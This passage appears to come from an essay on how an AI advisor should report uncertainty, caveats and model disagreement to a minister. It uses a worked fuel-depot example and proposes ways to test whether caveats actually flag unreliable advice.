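An AI advisor that reported only its conclusion might write this to the minister:

> I recommend moving the fuel. There is a 52 percent chance of an attack in the next 30 days, and moving it is worthwhile if that chance is above 40 percent.

The arithmetic is correct, but the minister cannot tell that one of the three models reverses the choice. A full version would tell her at once:

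> We recommend moving the fuel this week. We estimate a 52 percent chance of an attack in the next 30 days, and moving the fuel is worthwhile above 40 percent. The estimate is the average of three models' results (30, 55 and 70 percent). Our confidence in it is low, because the models disagree and have no record of forecasting this group's attacks. If you give the lowest result more than about 70 percent of the weight, leaving the fuel is the better choice. The 30 percent comes from five years of attack records that end in March. The 55 percent also uses sightings of the group's vehicles from the past two weeks, mostly from one informant. The 70 percent comes from a simulation of how the group chooses targets, which relies on the same sightings. All three models cover attacks by road, but none covers drones or help from someone inside the depot. The group could also watch the fuel leave and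 attack it on the road or at the new site. If such an attack had more than about a 23 percent chance of destroying the fuel, moving it would no longer be worthwhile. The two higher estimates assume that the group has crossed the river. If patrols find its vehicles still on the far side on Thursday, we would disregard both estimates and recommend leaving the fuel where it is. Moving only the easiest 60 percent would cost about the same on average, and less if the lowest estimate is right.

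The 70 percent in the first paragraph of the full brief is roughly the weight the minister would have to give the dissenting model before changing her mind. If she gives it a weight of *w* and splits the rest equally between the other two models, whose average is 0.625, the combined probability is 0.3*w* + 0.625(1 − *w*). This falls below 0.4 when *w* is above 0.69.

The original threshold relied on an unstated assumption that moving the fuel always saves it, which the 23 percent figure corrects. If an attack after the move would destroy the fuel with probability *f*, moving it reduces the expected loss by only 10*p*(1 − *f*) million dollars. With *p* at 0.52, this is less than the $4 million cost of moving it once *f* exceeds about 0.23. The crossover calculation in Vietnam would have benefited from a similar line about how the enemy could respond.

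Describing the data's origin also changes how the minister should read the disagreement. The two higher estimates depend mostly on the same informant, so the minister should not treat them as a majority against the third. If the informant is wrong, only the 30 percent estimate is left. A reader of the short version would have no reason to ask about him.

### How well the evidence supports each part

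| Part of the brief | Best available support |
| --- | --- |
| A number beside the likelihood term | Experiments on how readers interpret the terms |
| Confidence in its own sentence | Precedent in ICD 203 |
| Age and origin of the data | Precedent in ICD 203 |
| What the models cover and omit | Precedent in the 2011 bank guidance; one experiment on disclosing limitations found little effect |
| Results under rival models | Precedent in the bank guidance and robust decision making; experiments show that numerical ranges cost little trust |
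| How an opponent could defeat the plan | Mostly argument, with support from the historical cases |
| What would show that the models are failing | Precedent in ICD 203 |

Only the first of these has direct experimental support, and those experiments measured whether readers understood a term, not whether they made better decisions. The support for ranges is indirect, because it comes from experiments on trust in official statistics, in which nobody had to choose between options that different models favoured.

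The reason to discuss the opponent's reply is that planners have repeatedly failed to consider it, from the troop requests of 1967 to the database in Millennium Challenge. ICD 203 asks analysts to consider whether an enemy has deceived their sources, but it does not specifically ask how the enemy might respond to the plan. An advisor that names a way to defeat the plan gives the reader something to investigate, which seems useful even without a trial. Far-fetched countermeasures could frighten a minister out of a sound decision, so the advisor should estimate how likely each one is to work.

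### Caveats that people ignore or remove

Many chatbots display a notice that AI can make mistakes. Because the notice accompanies every answer, readers learn nothing from it about any particular answer and soon stop noticing it. An advisor can avoid this by mentioning an uncertainty only if it could plausibly change the decision. A shorter brief could leave out the difference between 55 and 70 percent, since the ministry should make the same decision about moving the fuel at either figure. The difference between 30 and 52 percent would change that decision because the threshold lies between them.

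Busy people may also not read to the end. ICD 203 requires the main message at the beginning, and the fuel brief puts the strongest reason for doubt there too, so a minister who reads only two sentences still learns that one model gives a conflicting result. The length can depend on the stakes, much as the OCC suggests for controls. A page is reasonable for $10 million of fuel, but staff who got a page about an order of printer paper would learn to skip the next one.

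More detail can do harm even when people read it. In the experiment with medical questions, people who saw a confidence score for each step of the reasoning opened fewer source links. This is a reason for an AI advisor to ask for a specific check, such as sending a patrol to the river, rather than only describe doubt.

Stopping an organisation from deleting a caveat is much harder than wording one well. Better wording would not have kept the omitted warnings in the British dossier on Iraq. The bank guidance at least identifies what a critic needs, including the knowledge to object and the standing to get something changed. The intelligence agencies have an ombuds, an official who hears analysts' complaints that someone has distorted their work.

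An organisation can also make deletion easier to detect by attaching the advisor's original output to every document that draws on it and sending a copy to an office that doesn't report to the decision maker. Someone could then compare the two versions, which a reader of the false report on the Chinese ship could not do. This would not restrain a leader who controls both offices, and officials might stop asking the advisor questions whose answers they did not want on record.

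### Testing a caveat

A caveat is informative only if it appears more often when the advice is wrong than when it is right. An organisation can check this by comparing two rates:

strength of a caveat = P(caveat appears if advice is wrong) / P(caveat appears if advice is right)

Suppose an advisor has made 200 recommendations, of which 150 were right and 50 wrong. A caveat attached to all of them has a strength of one, so it gives no information about which are wrong. Another caveat appears on 30 of the wrong recommendations (60 percent) and 30 of the right ones (20 percent), so its strength is three. Half of the recommendations with this second caveat are wrong, compared with 14 percent of those without it. Staff who check the 60 recommendations that carry it will find 30 errors, whereas 60 chosen at random would contain about 15.

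An advisor that attaches a caveat to every answer about an enemy's intentions and to none about his equipment will probably do well on this test, because questions about intentions are harder. But a commander with two questions about intentions would still not know which answer to doubt. Evaluators therefore need to make the comparison within each kind of question as well as overall.

Probabilities need a slightly different test, since a forecast of 70 percent is not wrong just because the event does not happen. The organisation can compare the Brier scores of forecasts with the caveat to those of similar forecasts without it. If the scores with the caveat are no worse, the caveat is not identifying the less reliable forecasts.

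Thompson and Smith describe a warning that can be tested this way. Their forecasting systems display a "purple light" when the model enters conditions that have never been explored or for which it has no data. The light warns users not to interpret the output as usual. Because a definite condition triggers it, researchers can run the system on past cases and count how often the forecast was poor with the light on and with it off. No definite condition triggers a language model's remark that "the situation is complex", but researchers can still record when the remark appears.

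People may still use a caveat badly even if it passes the test, and finding out whether they do requires an experiment like the one with the puzzle pieces. A ministry also may not see 50 wrong recommendations about fuel depots in a generation, so it could test the caveats on smaller questions that recur, such as where the group's vehicles will be next week. But a warning that works for those questions may still miss whatever makes the large decision unusual.
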